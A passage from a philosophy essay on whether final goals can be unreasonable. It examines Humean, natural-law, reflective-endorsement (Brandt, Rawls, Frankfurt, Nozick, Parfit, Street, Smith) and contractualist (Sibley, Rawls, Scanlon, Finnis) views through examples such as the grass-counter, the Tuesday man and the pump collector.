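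Grisez and colleagues reply that the same principles can be both pre-moral and moral. "Knowledge is a good to be pursued" is pre-moral in the sense that it guides children before any moral question arises. It becomes part of morality when it works together with all the other principles. Grisez and colleagues also allow that people can achieve goods such as friendship and inner peace immorally, although not truly or lastingly. An avenger, for example, brings his feelings and choices into harmony.

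They can therefore count the thieves as friends of a poor sort and criticise them at the second stage. But by using the word "truly" they concede something to the critics, since it implies that the full good has a moral standard built into it. The problem is smaller for the scholar, because we can say what it is for a child to be fed and for a man to know what is in a manuscript without using moral terms. So the two stages seem to separate cleanly for some goods and less cleanly for others. That would trouble a theorist who wanted to derive every moral principle from a neutral starting point, but we can still see the point of the scholar's purchase before judging whether it was reasonable.

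### When reason leaves several options open

Once the scholar's child is fed, asleep and well looked after, the scholar can spend the evening with a manuscript, write to a friend or practise the violin. The principles exclude none of these, and it would be strange to say that only one of them is reasonable.

In *Engaging Reason* (1999), Joseph Raz contrasts two pictures of human action. On the first, reasons require people to do whatever the balance of reasons favours, and if the balance is even, they can only pick arbitrarily. On the second, which he prefers, reasons usually make several options *eligible*, and a person chooses among them by deciding what she wants to do. A reason for an option shows why it would make sense to take it, but she would not necessarily be at fault for taking another.

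Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that options can be eligible without being equal in value. He considers a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two were equal in value, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better career. It doesn't seem to, so they weren't equal. Grant (2014), in a thesis on judicial reasoning, adds that even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct choice. He concludes that incommensurable values create a "range of reasonableness" within which a person may decide either way, although the decision is in a sense arbitrary.

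Natural law theorists also leave room for choice. Grisez and colleagues note that someone may rightly judge that she should get an education and still have many acceptable ways to get one. But they expect a kind of moral taste to help her find the one that suits her best, and Grisez thinks her gifts and circumstances are signs of what God intends her to do. Raz leaves more to the person herself, so the scholar who prefers to play the violin tonight may do so without any sign that he was meant to.

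Raz can also explain how an eligible option stops being eligible without becoming any less attractive. Suppose the scholar has promised to take his child to the fair on Saturday, and a fascinating manuscript arrives on Friday night. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes Raz's view, an obligation involves both a reason to do something and *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. The promise gives the scholar a reason to go to the fair and a reason not to stay at home just because the manuscript is fascinating. He doesn't have to decide whether reading it would be more valuable than going to the fair. If the child had a fever on Saturday morning, that would be a good reason to stay at home, because the promise wasn't meant to exclude it.

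## Can reflection and consistency alone show a goal to be unreasonable?

Natural law theorists criticise the scholar who lets his child go hungry by appealing to a list of goods and to principles for treating them, but a follower of Hume can reject both. Several philosophers have tried to criticise ends without relying on either. They ask how a person's goals would change if he learned more, reflected longer or examined his own desires. If he would then give up a goal, he can't dismiss their criticism of it as somebody else's taste.

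### Brandt's exposure to the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed the best-known version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought the only way to criticise a desire is to show what it would become if facts and logic influenced it as much as possible. He called this test "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, considers the name misleading because Brandt did not mean any actual school of therapy.

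In Brandt's procedure, the person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate moment. Nobody may reward or punish him, use evaluative language, back the advice with their prestige or even help him relax, because Brandt feared that any of these could introduce values. He counts a desire for something for its own sake as irrational if it would not survive this process, and every other desire as rational.

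Some of the mistaken desires he had in mind rest on false beliefs. Others come from the surrounding culture, as when a man looks down on plumbing because his friends do, though he would enjoy the work. A woman may also fear all dogs because one bit her, and someone who grew up poor may hoard money he will never need. When the woman is about to cross the road to avoid a dog, she could picture the hundreds that have walked past her peacefully. Her fear is irrational if doing this would make it fade.

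The scholar would have to picture his child's hunger each time he reached for the grocery money. Many fathers would put the money back. But if the picture left him unmoved, his desire for the manuscripts would be rational by Brandt's definition.

Brandt accepted this kind of result. He said that some desires may resist any amount of information because people learned them so firmly when young, and that these count as rational. Sennett objects that they include the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and job. By Brandt's standard, a severely psychotic person on whom information has no effect would have only rational desires. Brandt could reply that he was writing about people who function normally, but Sennett thinks many of them have at least one desire that information can't change.

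Sennett suggests adding a third category, for desires that are neither rational nor irrational. Desires that information would create or strengthen could then be rational, those it would alter irrational, and those it would leave unchanged neither. This seems more natural than calling the alcoholic's craving rational. It would also give a critic little basis for judging most final ends, since few people came to love music or their children because of a set of facts.

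The problem with Brandt's test is that it treats surviving reflection on relevant information as what makes a desire rational. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, contrasts this with John Stuart Mill's claim that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both. Piper takes Mill to mean that their experience enables them to recognise the higher pleasure, not that their preference makes it higher. Brandt also counts information as relevant only if it would affect the desire. So if a drinker reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver, and still wants to drink himself into oblivion, the article was irrelevant, and no one can accuse him of ignoring relevant facts. Piper concludes that Brandt has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

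The instruction to represent facts vividly is a further problem because, as Velleman (1988) argues, people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want. A patient might still want an operation after studying the surgeon's diagrams but not after watching a film of it. If both are accurate, the facts alone don't determine whether her desire is rational. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of theories like Brandt's to two intuitions about value, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and argues that no single theory can accommodate both. The drinker seems to illustrate the conflict. He would still want oblivion after learning everything, but we doubt that he would have learned that it is worth having.

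### Rawls's plan of life and the man who counts grass

Brandt examines desires one at a time, whereas Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, judges a goal by its place in a whole life. Rawls holds that a person's good depends on the life plan he would choose with "deliberative rationality", an idea adapted from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Someone choosing this way knows all the relevant facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and accurately imagines what carrying out each plan would be like.

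Some choices between plans are easy. A tourist should choose Paris over Rome if she can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome and more, or if she can do the same things in either city but is more likely to succeed in Paris. Often neither plan has such an advantage, and then Rawls thinks she must simply judge how much she wants each thing.

A person who reflected on her goals would drop several kinds, including impossible ones. Rawls's example is proving that π is an algebraic number, meaning a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians have proved that it isn't one. Hubin denies that impossibility alone makes such a desire irrational, at least when we judge a person by his own beliefs and he has no reason to think the goal is impossible. Rawls can agree, since he distinguishes the plan that full information would support from the plan that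 makes sense given what a person knows.

Rawls also tells people to ask where their desires came from. An aversion may be left over from a childhood accident, or a craving from a period of hardship. But he doesn't reject desires just because of their origin. Someone who became obsessed with food because he went hungry as a boy might now be a contented chef, and Rawls would count his desire as rational if it fits a rational plan.

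We can't infer from any of this what people will end up pursuing. Rawls uses a psychological generalisation, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle, to explain why friendship, knowledge and meaningful work have a large place in most rational plans. According to this principle, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed or complex. For example, someone who plays chess and draughts equally well will generally prefer chess, the more complex game.

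Rawls did not want his definition of a person's good to depend on that generalisation, so he imagined an exception to it. This man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says we would look for another explanation first. Perhaps the man has a neurotic fear of people and counts grass to avoid them, in which case reflection might free him. But if it is his nature to enjoy nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepts that a plan centred on counting grass is good for him.

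To see why that last condition is important, suppose a doctor develops a safe pill that would enable the man to enjoy friendship and music as well as counting grass. Rawls thinks that, other things equal, people should prefer the plan that develops wider interests, and he considers the objection that a person can't miss what he has never wanted. He answers that pursuing wider interests tends to increase the proportion of a person's aims that he achieves, and that human beings have a higher-order desire for the wider plan. Neither answer gives the grass-counter a reason to take the pill. Rawls admits that the first benefit disappears when someone's existing aims are already secure, and this man's aim is secure because there is plenty of grass. The higher-order desire comes from the Aristotelian Principle, which doesn't apply to him. He could listen to the doctor, accurately imagine enjoying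 friendship and music, and still prefer to keep counting grass without taking the pill.

### Frankfurt on wanting to want

The grass-counter might still be ashamed of his hobby. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals partly because they care which of their desires move them to act. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants a different desire to guide what he does, and feels helpless when he takes the drug. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

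To use this as a test of goals, a person asks which of his desires he wants to act on and disowns the rest. The unwilling addict's craving would fail, and so would the envy of a woman who hates being envious. The willing addict's craving would pass, as would the scholar's devotion to manuscripts if he is proud of it. This is consistent with Frankfurt's aim, which was to explain free will and what makes a desire truly someone's own, since a desire can be someone's own without being good.

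Gary Watson raised the standard objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is just another desire, so why should it have authority over a first-order desire? A man with a strict upbringing may love dancing and wish that he didn't, and his friends may think he should get rid of the wish instead. If he needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, he may then need a fourth. Frankfurt replied that people can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises for them, which he later called being wholehearted. This stops the regress, but people can be wholehearted about almost anything.

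A person may also have good reason to keep inconsistent desires. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett defend ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, against philosophers who treat emotional harmony as an ideal. Suppose a woman accepts a job abroad while her father is ill. She may still want to be at home, and it isn't obvious that losing that desire would make her more reasonable. So a critic can't assume that a goal is defective just because the person has mixed feelings about it.

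Frankfurt thought that some wholehearted preferences are not sane. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2006), he discusses Hume's man who would let the world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger. Frankfurt agrees that the man makes no logical error, but thinks something is badly wrong with his will. Many people will share that judgement, but it doesn't follow from anything about second-order desires, because the man may be entirely happy with his preference.

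### Nozick's further conditions

Robert Nozick also wanted an answer to Hume's man. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he started with the axioms of utility theory and looked for further conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet.

Several of these conditions concern how a person regards her own preferences. She should prefer, other things being equal, to satisfy the axioms. She should not, for example, prefer tea to coffee while preferring to have the opposite preference. She should also prefer, other things being equal, to have what she needs to form preferences and act on them, such as her life and a working mind. Other conditions connect her preferences with her beliefs. She should not adopt a goal that she knows she has no chance of achieving, and she should not have preferences that she would lose if she learned what caused them.

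To apply these conditions, a person checks her preferences against one another and against what she knows about herself and the world. The traveller who pays to go round in circles can't defend her preferences by saying that she likes them to be circular. Someone who discovers that she wants a career only because an advertisement frightened her as a child may stop wanting it.

Nozick's condition about life and a working mind requires Hume's man to have some preference for saving the world, since he will presumably die with it. But the condition applies only when other things are equal, and he can say that his finger matters more. If he could survive the catastrophe in a comfortable shelter, the condition would give him no reason to object to it. Nozick's conditions therefore make it a little harder to be indifferent to one's own survival, but not to everyone else's.

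The grass-counter easily meets Nozick's conditions. He is glad that he likes grass, he can always find more of it, and he takes care of himself so that he can go on counting. Nozick offered the conditions as a start on a theory of rational goals. They exclude some goals that the standard axioms permit, but very few that someone has thought about and is content with.

### Agony on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes an imaginary man who is meant to pass tests like these and still seem irrational. The man is a hedonist who cares greatly and equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his experiences as he would on any other day. But if he has to schedule an operation, he will choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.

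Parfit rules out every mistake that might explain this indifference. The man knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He has no religious or superstitious beliefs about it. Brandt's vivid information would therefore change his preference only if dwelling on the pain happened to change his feelings. He also need not be ashamed of his indifference, and at any given moment he can rank all his options consistently.

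Parfit argues that the pattern is still irrational. The man prefers agony to mild pain simply because the agony will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit writes, "This is no reason." In his view, someone who prefers the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. If he is right, a preference can be irrational without resting on a false belief or conflicting with another preference, contrary to what Hume held.

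Rawls would also criticise the man. He says that "mere temporal position" is no reason to favour one moment of a life over another, and that a person at one time must not be able to complain about what he did at another. During the surgery on Tuesday, the man could certainly complain about what he chose on Monday. But a person with full information and a perfect imagination wouldn't arrive at Rawls's rule about time unless he already gave equal weight to each day. Rawls gets this result because his account of good deliberation already includes the rule.

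### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent values and what follows from those values. Opponents of such theories cite ideally coherent eccentrics, such as a perfectly consistent Caligula who lives to torture people. The theories imply that he has reason to torture. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Street 2009) argues that these examples seem decisive only because their inventors say so little about them. Readers imagine an ordinary human being, who would be making a mistake by his own standards. Street therefore asks what it would be like to live as someone who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays.

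Richard Chappell (not the Chappell who reviewed Murphy's book) sets out her two interpretations in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one of them, the man's preferences change at midnight. He calmly books the operation on Monday, wakes on Tuesday in horror, and tries to cancel it. Foreseeing this, he might hide the telephone from himself on Monday evening. It is almost as though a different agent took over his body once a week, and the usual agent arranged for that one to suffer in his place. We may well object to this, but our objection seems to be that one agent is mistreating another, and we can make it without saying that the Monday agent has misjudged his own reasons.

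On the other interpretation, the man is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy, and imagines that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but it doesn't trouble him, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the heat of hot coals. He doesn't dread the operation beforehand, want it to stop while it is happening, or regret it on Wednesday, so he sees the dentist on Tuesdays. Described this way, Indy seems lucky, and hardly anyone would want to correct him.

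Street concludes that a thoroughly coherent eccentric makes no mistake about his reasons. We can find his values strange or horrifying by our own standards, and we have every reason to stop Caligula. But to call him mistaken, rather than dangerous or vile, we would have to believe that some truths about reasons hold whatever anybody values. Street has argued elsewhere that we could hardly expect to know such truths, because natural selection shaped human values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it matched those truths. A creature with a different evolutionary history would be just as sure of its own values.

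Street sometimes compares this situation to a lottery. Many systems of values are coherent, so if only one of them is true independently of us, we have probably drawn a losing ticket, like Caligula and the grass-counter. The comparison is open to doubt, because people give every lottery ticket the same chance on the basis of knowing how the draw works, and nobody knows anything similar about values. A critic who thinks that torture is obviously bad needn't start by giving Caligula's values the same odds as his own. But he does need to explain to Street why his confidence should count for more than Caligula's.

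Chappell replies that Indy differs from the man Parfit described. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference therefore follows a change in his experience, and anyone might prefer to have pain when it won't make them suffer. In Parfit's case, the man's psychology is the same all week, and he discounts Tuesday's pain only because it falls on a Tuesday. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, he finds the pain as dreadful as on any other day.

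Chappell then offers Indy a choice. He can suffer intensely on a Tuesday, after being tricked into believing it is Wednesday, or moderately on an actual Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

This shows that Indy's comfortable life does not vindicate the pure Tuesday man, but not that he is mistaken, because Chappell claims only that the man's indifference seems intuitively as irrational as ever. Street could accept this description of him and still deny that he is mistaken. Such a man would be so unlike any creature we have met that our intuitions about him may not be good evidence.

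The critic can say a little more, however. The Tuesday man already cares about suffering. He minds pain on any day while it lasts, and he minds future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When we ask what is different about next Tuesday's pain, he can only answer that it falls on a Tuesday. We can object to this without adding any good to his list of concerns. We need only a second-order principle, such as "do not treat two pains differently without a ground", which resembles Finnis's rule against arbitrary preferences among persons but applies to days.

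But this principle requires more than coherence. The man can say that he wants to avoid pain-not-on-a-future-Tuesday, much as Maurice distinguished two ways of staying at home. Rejecting this description requires deciding that the day of the week isn't the kind of difference that can matter. Broome thought a Humean could not make this judgement about content.

### Smith on whether rational people would agree

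Michael Smith hoped that reflection itself could show whether a goal is reasonable. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes making one's desires more unified, by looking for general desires that explain the particular ones and dropping those that don't fit. A woman who wants to help her brother, her neighbour and a stranger with a flat tyre might come to want to help anyone in trouble. She may then find no basis for ignoring people abroad.

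Smith claimed that all fully rational people would converge in this way on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, neither Caligula nor the Tuesday man could be fully rational, and we could criticise their goals without a prior list of goods. Smith thought that people already assume something like this when they argue about reasons, since they argue as if everyone could reach the same answer. He also thought that a desire that survived reflection only because of where somebody happened to start would be too arbitrary to give anyone a reason. He pointed to moral questions, such as slavery, on which argument has produced wide agreement. Remaining disagreements might be due to ignorance or bad reasoning.

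Unifying desires need not make people's desires more alike, though. Suppose the Tuesday man notices that he ignores pain on his own future Tuesdays but worries about pain on his sister's. He could make his desires more systematic by ceasing to worry about hers. He would then have a simple general principle, that pain on future Tuesdays doesn't matter, but he would be odder than before. The agreement about slavery arose among human beings, who have similar needs and live alongside one another, so it is little evidence of what would happen to somebody who began with Caligula's desires.

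Smith could make convergence certain by including concern for other people, or equal concern for every day, in the definition of full rationality. But then the result would come from the definition rather than from reflection and consistency alone, as it does when Rawls requires people to ignore temporal position. And if people merely assume convergence when they talk about reasons, they could be wrong. Smith accepted that without convergence there are no reasons of the kind he was describing.

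Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) reconsidered whether we can criticise people's intrinsic desires on rational grounds. He now thinks his earlier answer was wrong, and looks for a more promising one in the metaphysics of agency.

### Criticising a goal that survives

People would probably give up most of the goals that actually get called unreasonable if they were better informed, planned more carefully and examined themselves. A fanatic usually believes something false, a miser is often afraid of a poverty that will never return, and many addicts wish they could stop. The scholar might give up his manuscripts if he paid real attention to his child. If a critic can show that a goal rests on error or ignorance, or that the person himself rejects it, even a Humean can accept the criticism, and the person may come to accept it too.

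If the goal survives these procedures, they give the critic no further argument against it. He can still call Caligula cruel, as Williams allowed, and lock him up. But to call the goal unreasonable, he has to claim that some facts count for or against having an aim, whatever the person would think of them after reflection. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, considers this the deepest disagreement between desire-based and value-based theories. The two kinds of theory often imply the same actions, because what people want is usually worth having. But Parfit thinks that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having the desires on which we act, and that desire-based theories cannot include such reasons.

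How much the critic has to claim depends on whom he is criticising. Against the Tuesday man, he need only claim that the name of a day is no reason to ignore a pain. That claim won't help him against the grass-counter, who can treat like cases alike. The critic would have to say that friendship and music are worth having even for someone who can't enjoy them. Even then, the grass-counter seems more unfortunate than unreasonable, unless he turns down the pill. Caligula's own concerns may be in perfect order. The objection to him is the suffering of the people he tortures, which counts in these procedures only if he already cares about it or would come to care.

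## Is a goal unreasonable because of what it does to others?

Caligula's victims have a complaint against him, whether or not he would care about it after reflection. Some moral and political philosophers explain unreasonableness in terms of such complaints. They use "rational" to mean pursuing one's own ends intelligently, and "reasonable" to mean being willing to limit that pursuit to terms other people could accept.

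### Sibley's two partners

W. M. Sibley drew this distinction in *The Rational versus the Reasonable* (1953). He imagines two people, A and B, with equally strong claims to a sum of money, such as the commission on a sale they both helped to make. A can keep all of it, and does so knowing exactly what this means for B. Most of us would call A selfish, and if B had protested, we would also call A unreasonable. But Sibley thinks we would have no ground for calling A irrational, in the sense of foolish, unless A had misjudged his own interests, perhaps by forgetting that B could ruin his business. Plato argued in the *Republic* that injustice always harms the unjust person. Sibley allows that this may be true, but showing it takes a further argument about human nature, so "unreasonable" can't just mean "foolish".

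Sibley's idea of rationality includes more than efficiency. A rational person understands his ends and how they affect other people, chooses the end he would prefer after informed reflection, and doesn't let his emotions divert him. A can do all of this. He can even study B's interests closely, because a ruined partner might sue. But unlike an impartial spectator, he doesn't count the harm to B as a reason against his plan.

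We can therefore infer from someone's rationality that he will pursue his ends intelligently, but not what those ends are. If he is reasonable, he is willing to justify what he does by a principle that everyone concerned can appeal to, and he treats harm to them as relevant in itself.

Sibley argues that A need not be irrational even if he is rich and B is desperate, because whether it would be better for B to have the money depends on whose point of view we take. An impartial and sympathetic spectator would prefer B to have it, but A values only his own wealth.

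Sibley agrees with Hume that reason can't make anyone choose to be reasonable. Someone who lacks the desire to be reasonable may acquire it in other ways, but argument alone won't give it to him. A Humean can therefore accept Sibley's whole account and still deny that A has made a mistake. A is unreasonable towards others because he lacks a certain disposition, but it doesn't follow that he has failed to respond to any reason he has.

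### Rawls on fair terms

Rawls later took up Sibley's distinction, as Xavier notes in *O racional versus o razoável* (2025), a Portuguese translation of Sibley's article. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) connects it with cooperation between equals. Reasonable people are ready to propose fair terms or accept them from others. They keep to these terms even when this somewhat harms their own interests, provided they can expect others to do the same. A landlord who owns the only housing near a factory may be rational to double the rent, but his tenants can call the demand unreasonable.

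In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) adds a second mark of reasonable people. They accept that evidence and values are hard to weigh, so others can disagree with them about religion or the good life without being unreasonable. They therefore tolerate views they think are wrong.

Young (2005), in *The (Un)Reasonableness of Rawlsian Rationality*, quotes Rawls's claim that the reasonable and the rational are "two distinct and independent" ideas. Rawls does not try to derive either from the other. The reasonable is hard to derive from the rational because fairness reliably serves a person's interests only among people who can hurt one another, and the landlord may have nothing to fear from his tenants. Deriving the rational from the reasonable looks no easier, because being ready to keep to fair terms doesn't determine what a person should want from cooperating.

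In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls called his theory part of the theory of rational choice, but he later said this was simply a mistake. In his thought experiment, rational representatives choose principles of justice for citizens from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether those citizens are rich or poor, or what their religion is. A representative who knew that his citizen was rich could rationally insist on low taxes. Rawls imposes the veil because he thinks it is a reasonable constraint on the bargaining, and he gives the reasonable absolute priority over the rational.

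*Finding Reasons for Being Reasonable* (2015) argues that Rawls's own arguments suggest the reasonable derives from the rational after all, and that he uses the term "reasonable" to support more than it legitimately can. It is hard to say what Rawls could offer the landlord. If Rawls says that fairness will benefit the landlord in the end, he is appealing to rationality. If he says that the tenants are the landlord's equals, the landlord may agree and still not see why he should charge them less. Rawls can reply that he is writing for citizens of a democracy who already think of society as fair cooperation. That is a sensible audience for a theory of justice, but it leaves out someone like Caligula, who doesn't think of society that way.

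### Scanlon's test

T. M. Scanlon applied a similar idea to right and wrong between individuals. According to his *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism, an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. The principles are meant to be a basis for informed and unforced general agreement. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes a further condition that the people rejecting principles also aim to find ones that others could not reasonably reject. So a burglar can't reasonably reject a rule against burglary just because he wants to keep burgling.

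To apply the test, we compare the complaints people would have under different principles. Roughly, someone can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens him heavily and some alternative would burden nobody as much. Adams (2001) sees the appeal of this approach, because it's hard to see how someone can complain that a requirement is unfair to him if he grants that he couldn't reasonably reject the principles that impose it. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, also finds the ideal of being able to justify oneself to others immensely appealing.

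But Adams asks whether there are any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If there were none, every act would be wrong on the wording above, since someone could reasonably reject any principles that permitted it. Comparing complaints makes this less likely, because one available principle will usually leave the worst-off person with less to complain about than the others do. This answer assumes we can rank complaints of very different kinds. A natural law theorist who denies that goods have a common measure will doubt that we always can.

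### The collector and the waterworks

Suppose a man wants to own a complete set of the water pumps made by a foundry that closed a century ago. For thirty years he buys them at farm sales. The last three he needs are in the town waterworks, where they supply nine thousand people. The company that owns the works is nearly bankrupt, so he quietly buys it and plans to take the pumps home, which will leave the town without running water for a year.

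While he was buying pumps at farm sales, he could appeal to a principle that lets people spend their own time and money on any hobby that leaves others with what they need. A neighbour might complain that the barn is an eyesore, but everyone with a hobby would have a stronger complaint against a principle that let neighbours forbid hobbies they dislike. So the neighbour can't reasonably reject the permissive principle.

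The new plan needs a different principle, perhaps that anyone who owns a service may shut it down because he wants its parts. The townspeople would complain of thirst and disease, and of having to carry every bucket of water from the next town. They would also have a complaint if the collector merely kept the power to shut the works, because they would depend on his whim for something they can't live without. If the principle instead forbade an owner to shut down a vital service until its users had another, the collector would complain that his set will stay three pumps short after thirty years of work, and that he can't do as he likes with property he has paid for. These complaints are real but much weaker than the town's, so he can't reasonably reject this principle, while the townspeople can reasonably reject any principle that permits his plan.

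His goal of owning the complete set of pumps hasn't changed since his first farm sale. We judge his pursuit of it differently now because completing the set requires other people to go without water. We would go back to our earlier judgement if he installed modern pumps before taking the old ones away.

Caligula, by contrast, wants people to suffer against their will, so he cannot get what he wants without giving someone a grave complaint. We can call a goal like this unreasonable towards others in itself, because no acceptable principle would permit anyone to pursue it, but few goals are of this kind.

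The verdict on the collector is less clear if the harm is small but widespread. Suppose he installs modern pumps first, but the work turns everybody's water brown for a day. Scanlon doesn't allow people to reject a principle because of how many people it burdens. So each resident can only weigh their own day of brown water against the collector's thirty years, and the collector's claim seems stronger. Parfit (2017) argues that Scanlon should drop this restriction. He imagines a principle requiring doctors to give one person twenty more years of life rather than a thousand other people five more years each. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably reject it, and it's hard to disagree.

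The restriction does help with the scholar whose edition would give a million readers a little pleasure if his child starved. We need only compare the child's complaint with that of any single reader, so we don't have to weigh a million pleasures against a life. Perhaps numbers should count when the individual burdens are similar in size, as in Parfit's case, but not when one person would lose everything and each of the others very little. Even then, it would be unclear what to do about the brown water.

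Suppose the collector listens to the town's complaints and is unmoved. Sibley would say that he is unreasonable and that argument may not change his mind. Scanlon thinks that people's reasons don't depend on their desires, so he can say that the collector has strong reason to care whether he can justify himself to the people he deprives of water. If so, the collector is responding badly to his reasons, and he is unreasonable in the wider sense as well as towards others. Williams would answer that the collector may simply be callous. We can't settle this by comparing complaints, because Scanlon and Williams disagree about whether the result gives the collector any reason to stop.

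### Does "reasonably reject" assume the answer?

Critics have argued that Scanlon's account is circular. If the townspeople can reasonably reject the collector's principle only because cutting off their water would be wrong, their rejection can't explain why cutting it off is wrong.

Scanlon can reply that their grounds are thirst, disease and dependence on a stranger's whim. We can recognise each of these as a reason to object before deciding whether the plan is wrong. This seems a good answer in the collector's case.

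It works less well for complaints about unequal treatment. Suppose the collector takes only some of the pumps, leaves enough water for half the town, and supplies the people whose surnames come first in the alphabet. A man called Young goes thirsty. Somebody would go thirsty however the water was divided, but he objects to losing out because of his name. That sounds like an objection to unfairness, and someone who saw nothing wrong with arbitrary treatment might not accept it as a reason to reject anything. Scanlon could say that people have reason to mind being passed over arbitrarily, whatever morality requires. Many people do mind it, but the critic can still ask whether they would if they didn't already think they were entitled to equal treatment.

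Other critics think the test is redundant. If the townspeople can reject the principle because it leaves them thirsty, their thirst already seems to explain why the plan is wrong. But suppose the fire brigade cuts off the same houses for a few hours to fight a fire in the next street, and the collector cuts them off for just as long to photograph his pumps. The residents are equally thirsty in both cases, but only the collector does wrong. Thirst alone can't explain this difference, so we need to compare the burdens each principle would place on everyone affected. The critics may answer that we could weigh the residents' thirst against the danger from the fire directly, without imagining anyone rejecting a principle. They may be right that we would usually reach the same verdict. Scanlon's supporters will say that this leaves out why the verdict matters to us, which is that we want to be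 able to justify ourselves to the people who went without water.

Rawls avoids the charge of circularity because he doesn't try to explain morality in non-moral terms. He declines to define "reasonable" and treats it as a basic intuitive moral idea whose meaning we gather from how people use it, so he has less to say to anyone who doesn't share the intuition.

### Finnis on truth and acceptance

Finnis, whose requirements of practical reasonableness include fairness between persons, objects to Rawls on different grounds. He argues that whether it is reasonable to act on a principle depends on whether the principle is true, not on whether other people would accept it. He still thinks natural law theorists can accept much of Rawls's ideal, including the view that government should aim mainly at peace and justice between people rather than at every part of their flourishing.

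Suppose the townspeople grew up believing that the owner of a waterworks may do whatever he likes with it, and they gladly agree to a year without water. Their agreement doesn't seem to make the collector's plan reasonable. Rawls could answer that the test is what free and equal citizens could reasonably accept, not what people actually agree to. Finnis can then ask what makes a plan reasonable to accept. If the answer is that the plan treats people as their real good requires, the test again depends on what is true about their good.

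Rawls doesn't deny that there are truths about these matters. In *Justice as Fairness* he considers someone who rejects constitutional government because they believe there is no salvation outside the church. Rawls replies that imposing this doctrine by law would be unreasonable, but he doesn't call it false. He thinks a believer could consistently hold that her religion is true and that forcing it on others would be unreasonable, since political power belongs equally to all citizens, and they will continue to disagree about religion. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* he therefore proposes that citizens arguing about fundamental political questions should replace doctrines of truth or right with an idea of the "politically reasonable". If someone insists that religious truth overrides this idea, Rawls calls the view politically unreasonable and adds that, within political liberalism,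 nothing more need be said.

This is a fairly good reply about the limits of state power. A Catholic and an atheist who share a government need a way to settle its powers without one first converting the other. But the reply doesn't help us judge whether a person's goal responds well to the reasons for and against it, because Rawls deliberately leaves that question aside. His reply also depends on other claims, such as that citizens should have an equal share of political power. Someone who rejects those claims will want to know why they are true, and calling him unreasonable doesn't answer that.

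Scanlon is less exposed to Finnis's objection because he doesn't set truth aside. In his view, whether the townspeople could reasonably reject a principle depends on the reasons they really have, so they can be wrong about it. If they agree to go without water because of a false belief about property, they could still reasonably reject a principle that permits the collector's plan. Finnis and Scanlon can agree that the plan is wrong, though Finnis would explain why by the goods at stake and fairness in dealing with them, without asking what anyone could reject.

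### When nobody can complain

Suppose a castaway lives alone on a fertile island with books and good tools. He could build a house, study the birds or plan an escape. Instead he spends forty years moving pebbles from one end of the beach to the other, eating just enough to keep going. He doesn't enjoy it and can't say what it is for. Many people would say he is wasting his life, but they can't criticise him on the basis of Scanlon's test, because moving the pebbles burdens nobody else.

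As Politika explains, Scanlon's theory covers the part of morality in which people make legitimate demands of each other on their own behalf. He didn't design the test for cases like the castaway's, so its failure to apply there isn't a defect in his account of what people owe to one another. But the account isn't a complete theory of reasonable goals.

A contractualist might look for someone who could complain about what the castaway does. Rawls thought that a person planning his life should leave his later self with no grounds for complaint, so we could imagine the castaway at sixty, with a ruined back, objecting to what he did at thirty. This extends the idea of fair terms to the stages of a single life, and it explains why we would criticise him if he came to regret the pebbles. But he may never regret them. If he is as content at sixty as at thirty, his older self has no complaint against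 his younger self. Anyone who still thinks his life was wasted must appeal to the worth of what he neglected, such as knowledge of the birds or the company he might have had if he had built a boat.

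## Would the same standards bind an agent that is not human?

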